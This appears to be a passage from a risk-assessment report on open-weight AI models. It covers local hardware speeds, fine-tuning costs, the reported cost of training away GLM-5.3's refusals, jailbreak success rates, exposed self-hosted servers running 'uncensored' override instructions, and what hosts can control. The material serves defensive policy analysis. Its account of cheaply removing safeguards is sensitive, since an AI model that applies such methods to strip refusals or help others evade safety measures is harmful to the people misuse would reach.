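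Connecting more Macs adds memory faster than speed. Four Macs ran DeepSeek V3.1 at 32.5 tokens per second, only 54% faster than one. The four also ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model too big for a single machine, at 28.3 tokens per second. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) found that a similar cluster wrote 5 tokens per second over an ordinary connection, and 25 on the same hardware after an Apple software update sped up the link.

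The M5 Ultra version, which Apple announced in August 2026, raises the bandwidth to 1.2 TB/s but still has at most 512 GB of memory, according to a guide by the software company Pinggy. GLM-5.2 only just fits in that memory at 4 bits. Kimi K3 as released would need four of these machines.

### Second-hand parts and the Optane machine

Old servers can hold a lot of memory, but it is slow. A commenter on Hacker News reported paying $2,000 for a used two-processor workstation with 768 GB of memory and running DeepSeek-R1 on it at 1 to 2 tokens per second.

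The best-known demonstration used Optane, a kind of memory that Intel no longer makes. Optane modules fit into the same slots as ordinary memory and are two or three times slower, but they sell second-hand for much less. A Reddit user called APFrisco described running Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters, on a home-built workstation. *Discontinued Optane local LLM powers a Kimi K2.5 desktop run* dates this account to 12 May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* lists the parts as 768 GB of Optane, 192 GB of ordinary memory acting as a cache, an older Xeon server processor and one RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming GPU with 12 GB of memory. The machine generated about 4 tokens per second.

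The speed is the builder's own figure, but it is plausible. Kimi K2 models have 32 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits the machine would have to read 64 GB each second to reach that speed, which a workstation of this type could manage. The demonstration shows that one person with a consumer GPU can run a trillion-parameter model, but the limited supply of used Optane restricts how many people could copy the build.

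Kimi K3 is harder to run on cheaper hardware. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises a user's report of running a 2-bit copy at that speed on 768 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 5090s. At the price quoted on Moonshot's page, that much DDR5 would cost about $24,000. 0dev's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* says another user, with 512 GB of memory and two RTX 6000 workstation GPUs, got 0.23 tokens per second.

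Some claims about cheap set-ups describe machines that nobody has built. The opening post of the discussion about memory prices gave a parts list, priced at $6,230 to $9,150, for running Kimi K3 at 3 to 6 tokens per second. Its author had not yet assembled the machine and assumed about 50 billion active parameters, half the real number. Other users objected that the memory alone would cost far more. An assessor should look for a measured speed before accepting a low price.

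### What slow output is good for

The table turns measured speeds into waiting times for one user.

| Model and machine | Tokens per second | 1,000 tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 at 3 bits, laptop reading from disk | 0.33 | 50 minutes | 9.6 years |
| Kimi K2.5, Optane workstation | 4 | 4 minutes | 290 days |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, one workstation GPU | 14.9 | 67 seconds | 78 days |
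| DeepSeek V3.1, one Mac Studio | 21.1 | 47 seconds | 55 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, two-processor server | 21.5 | 47 seconds | 54 days |

A thousand tokens is a fairly long answer, but many models write out their reasoning before answering. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics tests, the median response was about 4,000 tokens, and the longest 1% were each at least nearly 24,000. At 4 tokens per second, the median response would take about 17 minutes and the longest ones at least about 100 minutes. Such waits are tedious but would not stop someone who wanted a few detailed answers about something dangerous. Even the laptop could produce about 9,500 tokens in eight hours overnight.

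Agents are harder to judge because they read much more than they write. *TokTier* (2026) reports that agents read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million across 4,265 coding sessions. About 96% of the tokens they read were already in the cache, so they read about 12 new tokens for each one they wrote. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that 99.3% of the tokens agents read at one company came from the cache.

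Because a model processes its prompt in parallel, it reads new text faster than it writes. Wang and colleagues' server read long prompts at 1,200 to 1,800 tokens per second. The home machine that wrote 4 tokens per second with Kimi K3 could read prompts at 50 to 70 tokens per second.

In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on game programming, Kimi K3 read about 65,000 new tokens per task and wrote 28,000. The home machine would need about 18 minutes to read that many and nearly two hours to write its output. One task is therefore feasible if the machine keeps its cache. Reprocessing the 1.9 million cached tokens would add another nine hours. A thousand tasks would take three months even with a perfect cache.

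The choice of machine makes a large difference on longer projects. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) records 50 hours of agent work in which one set of agents read 49 million new tokens and wrote 4 million. The same work would take three weeks at the home machine's speeds and under three days at those of Wang and colleagues' server, although that server slows down in long conversations. Hosted coding agents are only about twice as fast as this server for a single user. *TraceLab* (2026) measured medians of 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for OpenAI's Codex.

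Hosts have a much larger advantage when a user wants many things done at once, because they can run hundreds of requests together. Running six requests at once raised the total output of Wang and colleagues' server by only 61%, to about 35 tokens per second, so 100 million tokens would still take a month. Ten Mac Studios working separately could write that much in under a week, but they would cost about $100,000. A host would charge $1,600 for the same output at the $16 per million output tokens that one charged for Llama 3.1 405B.

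Running a model slowly on local hardware is enough for harms that need only a few answers, such as help with one plan or one technical problem. An assessor should give the hardware barrier little weight for those uses, even for a model as large as Kimi K3. Around 4 tokens per second is too slow for long agent runs or for mass output such as personalised scam messages to millions of people. A machine that generates 20 tokens per second can support one persistent agent, but an attacker who wants hundreds of agents still needs data-centre GPUs or a hosting service.

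## Costing the removal of a large model's safeguards

Someone who can run a model may still find that it refuses to help with a crime. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it described several safeguards, which the reporters Baptista and Chen list as systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. A person who self-hosts the model can leave out the first two at no cost and only has to remove the trained refusals. An assessor therefore has to estimate how much hardware the removal needs, what it costs in total, and how many people have to pay for it.

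### Why altering a model can take more memory than running it

A machine only reads a model's parameters when running it, but fine-tuning changes them and requires the machine to store several extra numbers for each parameter it changes.

In each step of training, the model processes some example text and the software measures how far the output was from the desired one. It then calculates a gradient for each parameter, which is a number showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. The part of the program that makes the changes, called the optimiser, usually keeps two running averages of past gradients to steady the process. It also keeps a more precise copy of each parameter, because many of the changes are too small to register at 16 bits. In the usual set-up, each parameter takes up:

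- 2 bytes for the working copy
- 2 bytes for the gradient
- 4 bytes for the precise copy
- 8 bytes for the two running averages

Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters typically takes 16 bytes per parameter, eight times what the model needs to run at 16 bits. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 6.5 TB, or 81 GPUs with 80 GB each. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results kept from each layer to calculate the gradients, and this memory grows with the amount of text in each step. Some optimisers need less than 16 bytes per parameter because they store their running averages of the gradients in fewer bits.

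Freezing the original parameters and training a small set of new ones added to the model takes much less memory. The machine still has to hold the frozen weights, but it needs gradients and averages only for the additions. If these amount to 1% of the model, a generous allowance, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 65 GB on top of its 810 GB of weights.

The table applies both calculations to four models, before activations, and rounds the number of GPUs up to whole nodes of eight.

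| Model | Weights as released | Memory to train all parameters | 80 GB GPUs to train all parameters | Memory to train 1% added parameters | 80 GB GPUs to train 1% added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 6.5 TB | 88 | 875 GB | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 10.7 TB | 136 | 778 GB | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 756 GB | 12 TB | 152 | 876 GB | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 44.8 TB | 560 | 2,009 GB | 32 |

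Training a small set of added parameters takes about as many of these GPUs as running the model in its released form. Each setup leaves 400 to 550 GB of memory for activations and working space.

Mixture-of-experts models don't escape the larger figure by using few parameters at a time, because training the whole model changes every expert.

### Which memory figure to use

A risk assessment should use the smaller figure for removing safeguards, because an attacker will choose the working method that needs the least hardware. Training adds refusal to a model that already has the underlying knowledge, so removing it doesn't require changing everything else. A developer who assumed full fine-tuning would conclude that only someone with 152 GPUs could alter GLM-5.3, when two nodes may be enough.

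Even the larger figure is less of an obstacle than it looks, because an attacker can rent the GPUs for a short time. At $2 per GPU per hour, 152 GPUs cost about $7,300 a day. The total bill depends on GPU hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run), though a larger number of GPUs is also harder to find and connect.

Full fine-tuning is a better assumption when the attacker wants to change much of what the model can do, for example by training it on a large body of new material. That is a different project from removing the model's refusals and needs its own estimate.

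### What it cost to remove GLM-5.3's refusals

Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3 to remove its safeguards and published the results in September 2026. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that the work took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU hours, or about $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered copy refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions.

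Both dollar figures work out to $2 per GPU hour, so they cover computing but not the engineers' pay. Lambert's estimate for a larger model implies $4 an hour, which would raise the figures to $8,800 and $2,400. Neither amount would deter an organised group, and many individuals could afford the lower one.

On a single node of eight GPUs, 2,200 GPU hours would take eleven and a half days, and 600 would take just over three. To finish its safety testing and strengthen the safeguards, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after announcing the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access in the meantime. An experienced team could have undone the trained refusals in less than those two weeks.

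The difference between the two estimates is the part of the cost due to inexperience. If Anthropic's estimate is right, nearly three-quarters of the computing time was spent on work that a practised team would not have to repeat. An assessor should therefore expect the cost to fall as more people gain experience, even if GPU prices don't change.

If a model scores the same on science questions after its safeguards are removed, that is good evidence that it kept its general knowledge, but weaker evidence that it can still do long agent tasks as well as before. An assessor worried about such tasks should test an altered copy on them before assuming that it lost no ability.

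Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that the analysis ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could reflect genuine concern and also be good for business. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that Anthropic filed a month later to sell its shares to the public. The other side has a commercial interest too. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models and whose company sells the chips that run them.

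This interest gives more reason to doubt Anthropic's wording than to doubt its cost figures. Its analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" but, as Vonk notes, does not mention Z.ai's two-week delay. The delay and the refusal rate of over 90% show that Z.ai did build in safeguards, although these did not last once others had the weights. The low cost is easier to believe because other people achieved something similar. According to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release.

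### When there is nothing to remove

Some misuse doesn't require altering the model. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and some of them didn't change the weights. The same attacks failed against Claude, Anthropic's own model, partly because customers of a closed model can't edit its weights.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a different kind of gap in the previous version. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators downloaded the weights and ran them on rented cloud servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, such as to plan an attack or evade defences, even when the evaluators used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. They then gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws,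 without the malicious framing. The model never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns.

For that use, the cost of removing GLM-5.2's safeguards was zero. An assessor should therefore check what the released model already does, which can differ by subject, before estimating the cost of altering it. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

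CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because it tested only prompts, while an open-weight model is also vulnerable to changes in its weights. A low rate of compliance with harmful requests in such a test is useful to a host that serves the original model, but it shows very little about misuse by people who run their own copy.

### One party pays and everyone can download the result

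A person who has removed a model's refusals can put the altered weights online, where others can download them for free without repeating the work or knowing how to alter a model. At Anthropic's figure of $4,400, the removal costs an average of $44 per user if 100 people use the copy and 44 cents if 10,000 do.

The person who pays to remove a model's safeguards doesn't have to intend any harm. Many people dislike refusals for ordinary reasons, for example because a model wouldn't discuss a security bug with them. An attacker can benefit from their work without ever contacting them.

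The cost of running the model does not fall in this way, because the altered copy is as large as the original. Renting eight H200s for GLM-5.3 at $2 per GPU per hour would cost $384 a day, or about $11,500 for 30 days. Someone who had spent as much as Anthropic did to remove the refusals alone would have spent more on running the model than on altering it after twelve days. At an experienced team's costs, running the model would become the larger expense on the fourth day. Buying the server at Featherless's typical price of $370,000 would cost more than 80 times as much as Anthropic's alteration.

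Quantisation and offloading also work for altered copies. Yang and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 on a machine with a single workstation GPU. A similar machine could run an altered GLM-5.3, even though nobody could fine-tune the whole model on it. Some users may not need their own powerful hardware, if a host is willing to serve an altered copy.

The usual mistake in an assessment is to count the cost of altering the model once for each misuser. If 100 people each run an altered GLM-5.3 for 30 days on rented GPUs, their running costs total about $1.15 million. If one of them pays for the alteration and shares it, that adds $4,400, or less than 0.4% of the total. Counting it 100 times adds $440,000 and overstates the cost per person by 38%.

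The mistake does more damage when the assessor counts skill or equipment instead of money. An assessor who assumes that every misuser needs an engineer able to fine-tune a 750-billion-parameter model will wrongly rule out nearly all casual users and many organised groups, who only need someone who can download and start the altered copy. The assessor should instead ask whether anyone is able and willing to alter the model and publish the result. For a popular model, the assessor should assume that someone is, and that it will take days.

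A misuser does sometimes have to pay to remove the safeguards. An obscure model may not attract anyone else who wants to alter it. An attacker may also prefer to make an altered copy privately, because a stranger's could work badly or contain something hidden. Each new model also has to be altered separately, so people who rely on others' copies have to wait after every release, though with GLM-5.3 they waited only a few days.

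### Teaching a model something it cannot do

Removing refusals is cheap because the developer has already paid to train the abilities they block. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Anyone who removes the refusals gets the benefit of that training for free. Without it, an attacker who wanted the same ability would have had to build the practice tasks, find a way to grade the attempts and pay for the computing.

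Few developers publish what this kind of training costs, but DeepSeek did in a September 2025 article in *Nature*. It reported that turning the base version of DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, also at $2 an hour. That is 67 times the computing time Anthropic used to alter GLM-5.3, and 245 times what Anthropic estimated an experienced team would need.

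The comparison is rough. R1 learned to reason about many subjects, and a narrower skill could cost much less. But DeepSeek could rely heavily on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. Cyber attacks are similar, because a program can test whether an exploit works. In much of biology, checking an answer takes an expert or a laboratory experiment, so training by trial and error would be slower and more expensive. The $294,000 also leaves out salaries and the cost of the base model.

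Some developers hope to use this difference in cost as a safeguard. One approach is to leave harmful material out of the training data, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the subject instead of just removing a refusal. Another is to try to make the weights resist tampering. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* mentions a recent preprint that found that no current approach withstands every tampering attack. An assessor should therefore credit such a safeguard with no more than the cost of the cheapest attack known to defeat it.

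A high cost of teaching a model a harmful skill also protects less against misuse if the resulting model can be shared. A group that spent $300,000 on the training could publish the weights, and everyone else would again pay nothing for it. The group would have less reason to publish than a hobbyist who spent a few days removing some refusals, because the skill might be worth money and publishing it would attract attention. But a state or a well-funded group might share the weights anyway, and a thief or a careless employee could leak them.

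A developer can find out which of the two costs applies by removing the refusals from its own model before release and testing what the altered copy can do. If the copy helps competently with a harmful task, the assessment should put the cost of alteration at a few thousand dollars, paid once by somebody else. If the copy tries to help but fails, an attacker would have to teach it the skill. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, so it could have missed abilities in any subject where the model declined to answer. Running this test on a model like GLM-5.3 would cost a developer about as much as it cost Anthropic, which is a small sum for a company that can train a model of that size.

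## Finding out who depends on hosts

The costs worked out so far suggest that most people who use a very large model pay a host to run it. To judge what this means for misuse, an assessor needs to know what share of all users go through hosts and what share of harmful users do. Companies publish plenty of data relevant to the first share, but hardly anyone has data on the second, and the first is a poor substitute for it.

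### What the traffic figures count

Most published usage figures come from companies that pass requests on to hosts. One of them, OpenRouter, gives customers a single interface to hundreds of models and sends each request to a company that runs the model. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 26.8% to 71.7% in a year, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by Hugging Face.

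These numbers show customers moving from closed models to open-weight ones. They can't show how many people run open-weight models privately, because OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* count only tokens that pass through its own service.

Vercel runs a similar gateway for companies' applications and recorded even faster growth. Open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, as Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. But an assessor of misuse mostly wants to count people, and a few heavy users can greatly change a token count. In June, when open-weight models had 29% of the tokens, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts open-weight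 models' share of spending that month at less than 4%.

The traffic also includes many models that don't need a data centre. DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled nearly a fifth of Vercel's tokens in July, when open-weight models together handled 36%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. About half of the open-weight traffic therefore went to a model that Yang and colleagues ran on a single gaming GPU at more than 20 tokens per second. A single attacker could do the same, so an attacker's use of a host doesn't show that they depend on it.

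OpenRouter and Vercel also see only part of the hosted market. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the host Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers have customised. That is more than OpenRouter's entire traffic, and Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion. He calls the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably host a lot of open-weight models too, but he has not seen either company break down its usage by type of model.

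Comparisons over time will soon also get harder. On 16 November 2026, Hugging Face began sending its users' language-model requests through OpenRouter, which chooses among more than 80 providers (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). Part of any later rise in OpenRouter's traffic will come from requests that Hugging Face used to route itself.

### A study of hosted open-weight models

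*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this market. It uses data for October to December 2025 from AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes requests to hosts. It combines a sample of AI Ping's request logs with the hosts' model lists and prices, and adds tests of speed and compatibility.

Demand was concentrated in a few models. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which the study counts as one family, received 32.0% of the requests among the 16 families it compares. The top five families received 87.4%. The study doesn't publish how requests were divided between hosts, but it does report how many hosts offered each model. Of the 29 hosts on AI Ping's list, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1, so a customer turned away by one had 22 others to try.

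Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B were also popular. Qwen3-32B fits on one 80 GB GPU, so many customers were paying hosts for a model they could have run on modest equipment, as with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Vercel. Qwen2.5-72B kept its users after newer Qwen models came out, so a host that tightened its checks only on new releases would miss some of the demand.

The study is limited as evidence of who depends on hosts. It covers only customers of one company, AI Ping, and about 89% of their requests came from within China. People who run models privately don't appear in the company's logs. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits if readers conclude that routing requests between hosts is worthwhile. The researchers disclose this and describe their data as a sample, not a census. They could not confirm that each host was running the weights it listed, since hosts may quantise a model,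 fine-tune it or add safety filters.

### Downloads and surveys

Download counts include people who self-host, but they are hard to interpret. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads from Hugging Face and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which cites Hugging Face's summer report. The figures fit the idea that few people try to run very large models themselves.

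Download counts don't show how many people run a large model themselves. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 within 30 days. If each download were a different person running the model on eight H200s, they would need 3.3 million GPUs. Most of the downloads must therefore be something else, such as repeat downloads, automated systems or people who never got the model running. Download counts can also understate use, because a host can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

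Surveys reach people whom traffic data misses. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the research firm SlashData surveyed developers and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The most common obstacle, named by 27%, was high infrastructure or computing costs, and 23% named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling. So hardware is an obstacle even for some professional developers. But the 79% covers open models of every size, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to disclose it in a developer survey.

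None of these sources measures the share of a large model's users who access it through hosts. The evidence is consistent with a high share, but price is the best reason to expect one.

### When a host is cheaper than a node

A host charges for each token, while a node costs the same whether or not anyone is using it. The volume at which the two cost the same is:

break-even tokens per day = cost of the node per day ÷ host's price per token

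凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) gives GLM-5.2's list price as $4.40 per million output tokens. The model is the same size as GLM-5.3, so it needs eight H200s, which cost $384 a day at $2 per GPU per hour. Running it on those GPUs is cheaper than paying a host only above 87 million output tokens a day, or about 1,000 per second. Someone who needs a million a day, already a lot for one person, would pay a host $4.40.

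The table shows how the answer changes with the prices. The $1.62 is SnipVote's average for open-weight models on OpenRouter, many of which are smaller than GLM-5.2.

| Host's price per million output tokens | Break-even if GPUs cost $2 an hour | Break-even if GPUs cost $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $4.40 | 87 million tokens a day | 175 million tokens a day |
| $1.62 | 237 million tokens a day | 474 million tokens a day |

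If the node can't generate that many tokens in a day, it never becomes cheaper than the host. At the average price, it would have to generate more than 2,700 tokens per second continuously.

The table leaves out the charge for input tokens, which matters a great deal for agents. This charge averages $0.28 per million tokens on OpenRouter. At that price, a coding agent that reads 12 new tokens for each one it writes would cost about $4.98 per million tokens written. The break-even point would fall from 237 million to 77 million written tokens a day, and further if the host also charges for cached tokens.

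Li and colleagues report a real bill to compare with these estimates. About 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, with more than a billion input tokens and 660 million output tokens, cost 4,577 yuan (roughly $640) when AI Ping chose the hosts. The same money would rent one GPU at $2 an hour for a little over 13 days, and the GPU would have to generate about 570 tokens per second the whole time to do the same work. A business with steady traffic might keep a GPU that busy, but a person who asks questions now and then would leave it idle nearly all the time.

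Buying the hardware makes even less sense for light users. An H200 server typically costs $370,000, which would buy a million output tokens a day for 230 years at $4.40 per million.

Hosted prices have mostly fallen, which makes using a host more attractive than renting hardware. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). If rental prices had stayed the same, that would raise the break-even volume almost sixfold. However, some of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models, and some prices have risen. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. An assessor should therefore redo the calculation with the model's current price.

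### Why the share of all users can mislead

Running GLM-5.3 for a day on eight rented H200s costs about $380 more than sending a few questions to a host, and nobody else reads the prompts. Most people wouldn't pay that much to keep a conversation private, but a fraud ring might consider it cheap.

Harmful users may therefore choose hosts much less often than everyone else. Suppose a model has a million users, of whom 1,000 intend serious harm. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

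| | All users | Harmful users |
|---|---|---|
| Use a host | 950,000 (95%) | 400 (40%) |
| Run the model themselves | 50,000 (5%) | 600 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If every harmful user does the same amount of damage, tighter rules at hosts can prevent at most 40% of the harm, even though 95% of all users go through hosts. Reaching 40% would require hosts to identify every harmful customer and none of those customers to find another way to run the model. If hosts caught half of them, and a quarter of those then ran the model themselves, the rules would prevent 15% of the harm.

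Harm is unlikely to be spread evenly either. People with the money and skill to run a large model may also be better at using it. If each harmful self-hoster in the example did three times as much harm as each harmful customer of a host, hosts could prevent only 18% of the total harm.

An assessor can't infer how many harmful users depend on hosts from the figure for all users, because harmful users are such a small part of it. In the example, the overall share would round to 95% whether all 1,000 harmful users used hosts or none did. An assessor would do better to run the calculation with several values for the share of harmful users who use hosts, such as 20%, 40% and 80%, and see whether the decision changes.

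The true share probably varies by type of user. A casual misuser has the same reasons as any other light user to choose a host, and may not think about monitoring at all. Solaiman's example of the Cybertruck bomber, who used ChatGPT, fits that description. An organised group can more easily pay to avoid monitoring. The share could even be higher among some harmful users than in the general population, for instance if they need thousands of agents for a short time and have stolen an account to pay for them.

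### Self-hosted servers open to the internet

Some evidence about private use comes from people who left their servers exposed. Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own machine. By default only that machine can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports that the security firms SentinelOne and Censys found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries in 293 days of searching.

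The total overstates how many servers were available at any one time. More than a third appeared only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. A separate count posted on longform.social put the number of exposed servers on 11 May 2026 at 25,000 to 30,000. The site is a weak source, but its count is close to the size of that core.

Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the servers, followed by even smaller sizes. Kimi K3 has 200 times as many parameters as a 14-billion-parameter model. Of the quantised formats that SentinelLABS recorded, 72% were 4-bit, and it attributes these choices to the limits of ordinary hardware. The scan is therefore good evidence that self-hosting is common and that hardware limits which models people run, but it provides very little evidence about private use of the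 largest models.

It also gives only a lower bound on how many people had removed safeguards. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. But the researchers could read the instructions for only about a quarter of the models they observed. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management, they judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, a broader category that includes fraud, harassment and the theft of personal data. Neither figure includes models whose refusals someone had trained away, since these need no special instructions.

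A careful criminal would not leave a server open to strangers, so the scan probably misses the people an assessor most wants to know about. It does show another way to avoid hosts, which is to use someone else's exposed server. Anyone who finds one can send it requests for free while its owner pays for the electricity. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes attackers already probing servers to find out which models they offered. An attacker who wants to use a small model may therefore need neither their own hardware nor a host. Exposed servers that can run a model filling eight H200s are presumably much rarer, because few people own that equipment and those who do have more reason to protect it.

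### Which models criminals use

Reports of actual misuse mostly concern closed models. SentinelLABS notes that the leading AI companies have reported criminal organisations and state-backed groups using their services for spam, phishing, disinformation and break-ins. Lambert argued on 6 October 2026 that, based on public information, closed models rather than open-weight ones are the cause of most known attacks. Blanco (2026) reports his argument in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, an article on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb.

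These reports do show that monitoring doesn't drive every attacker away. Some use a closely monitored service even when they could download a model, perhaps because the service's model is better or easier to use. This suggests that a fair number of harmful users would also use open-weight models through hosts.

But the reports can't establish that attackers prefer closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read their customers' requests, and they employ people to search those requests for abuse and publish what they find. Nobody does that for self-hosted models. Even if attackers used closed and self-hosted models equally, almost all the published cases would involve closed models.

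Some security researchers expect open-weight models to become more important to criminals. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites uses of AI that CrowdStrike and Google have documented, such as writing malware and single-use attack scripts. He expects capable open-weight models to also let criminals find software flaws in secret and run long scams in which a fine-tuned model wins a victim's trust with little human supervision.

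Controls at hosts would be particularly poor at stopping the scams. A machine that writes 20 tokens per second could produce about 17,000 messages of 100 tokens each in a day, if it spent no time reading replies. A fraction of that would be enough to keep up conversations with hundreds of victims. Saxe's argument is a forecast, not a count of cases, but an organised group could obtain the hardware the scams would need.

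### A month without a known attack

Z.ai's release of the GLM-5.3 weights on 4 September 2026 partly tested these forecasts. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues warned that the model significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. In one of their tests, it built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. But Lambert found in early October, more than a month after the release, that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. He concluded that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

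Three weeks later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view but wrote that he was "nervous" about it. October had brought a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, including some in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, and reports of a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The disclosures don't show whether he was right, because a disclosure means that someone found a flaw, often in order to fix it, and usually doesn't identify which model helped. Lambert considers cryptocurrency thefts a poor indicator because they were common long before these models existed.

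The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the absence of reported attacks. Lambert cites the page as an example of how much else an attacker has to do, such as getting victims to visit it. Those steps take time, as does investigating a break-in, and the evidence may not show which model wrote the code.

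A month without reports of misuse is therefore stronger evidence if the misuse would have been easy to see. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that attackers are using GLM-5.3 for serious attacks. If such use had a 10% chance of becoming public within a month, a month without reports would lower that probability only to 47%. If the chance were 90%, the probability would fall to 9%. These numbers are also illustrative, but the same reasoning shows why one month can be strong evidence against a prediction of immediate, crippling attacks and hardly any evidence against quiet use by a few capable groups.

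The lack of reports is also weak evidence that hardware needs stopped attackers. They may have found GLM-5.3 too expensive to run, but they may also have been content with closed models or still preparing. Better evidence would come from the attackers' own machines. Police who seize a computer can check whether it holds model files, and a script that sends requests to a model normally contains the address it sends them to, which may belong to a host or to a private server. Such findings from even a few dozen cases would give an assessor a first real estimate of how many harmful users use hosts.

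## Judging what hosts can change after release

When an attacker uses a host, protection comes from what the host does between receiving a request and returning an answer. A host can change these safeguards at any time, but only for its own customers. An assessor therefore has to examine each host separately and distinguish the safeguards it uses from those it could use.

### The powers a host has

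A host chooses which models to offer and can add or drop one within days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and by 20 June SCRP (2026), a computing service at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, had replaced GLM-5.1 with it in its assistant. Dropping a model is even quicker, since the host only has to stop accepting requests for it. Software that honest customers built on the model then stops working, or behaves differently with the replacement. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, lists freedom from such changes among the benefits of open weights.

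This choice matters most for altered copies. Hugging Face carries thousands of "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A host that offers one gives customers a model without refusals and spares them the cost of hardware. Leaving these copies out of the catalogue inconveniences some researchers and hobbyists but few businesses. Copies that customers upload are harder to control, because many companies fine-tune models for ordinary work. Before serving an uploaded model, a host could test whether it refuses plainly harmful requests, though a security company may have a good reason to want one that doesn't.

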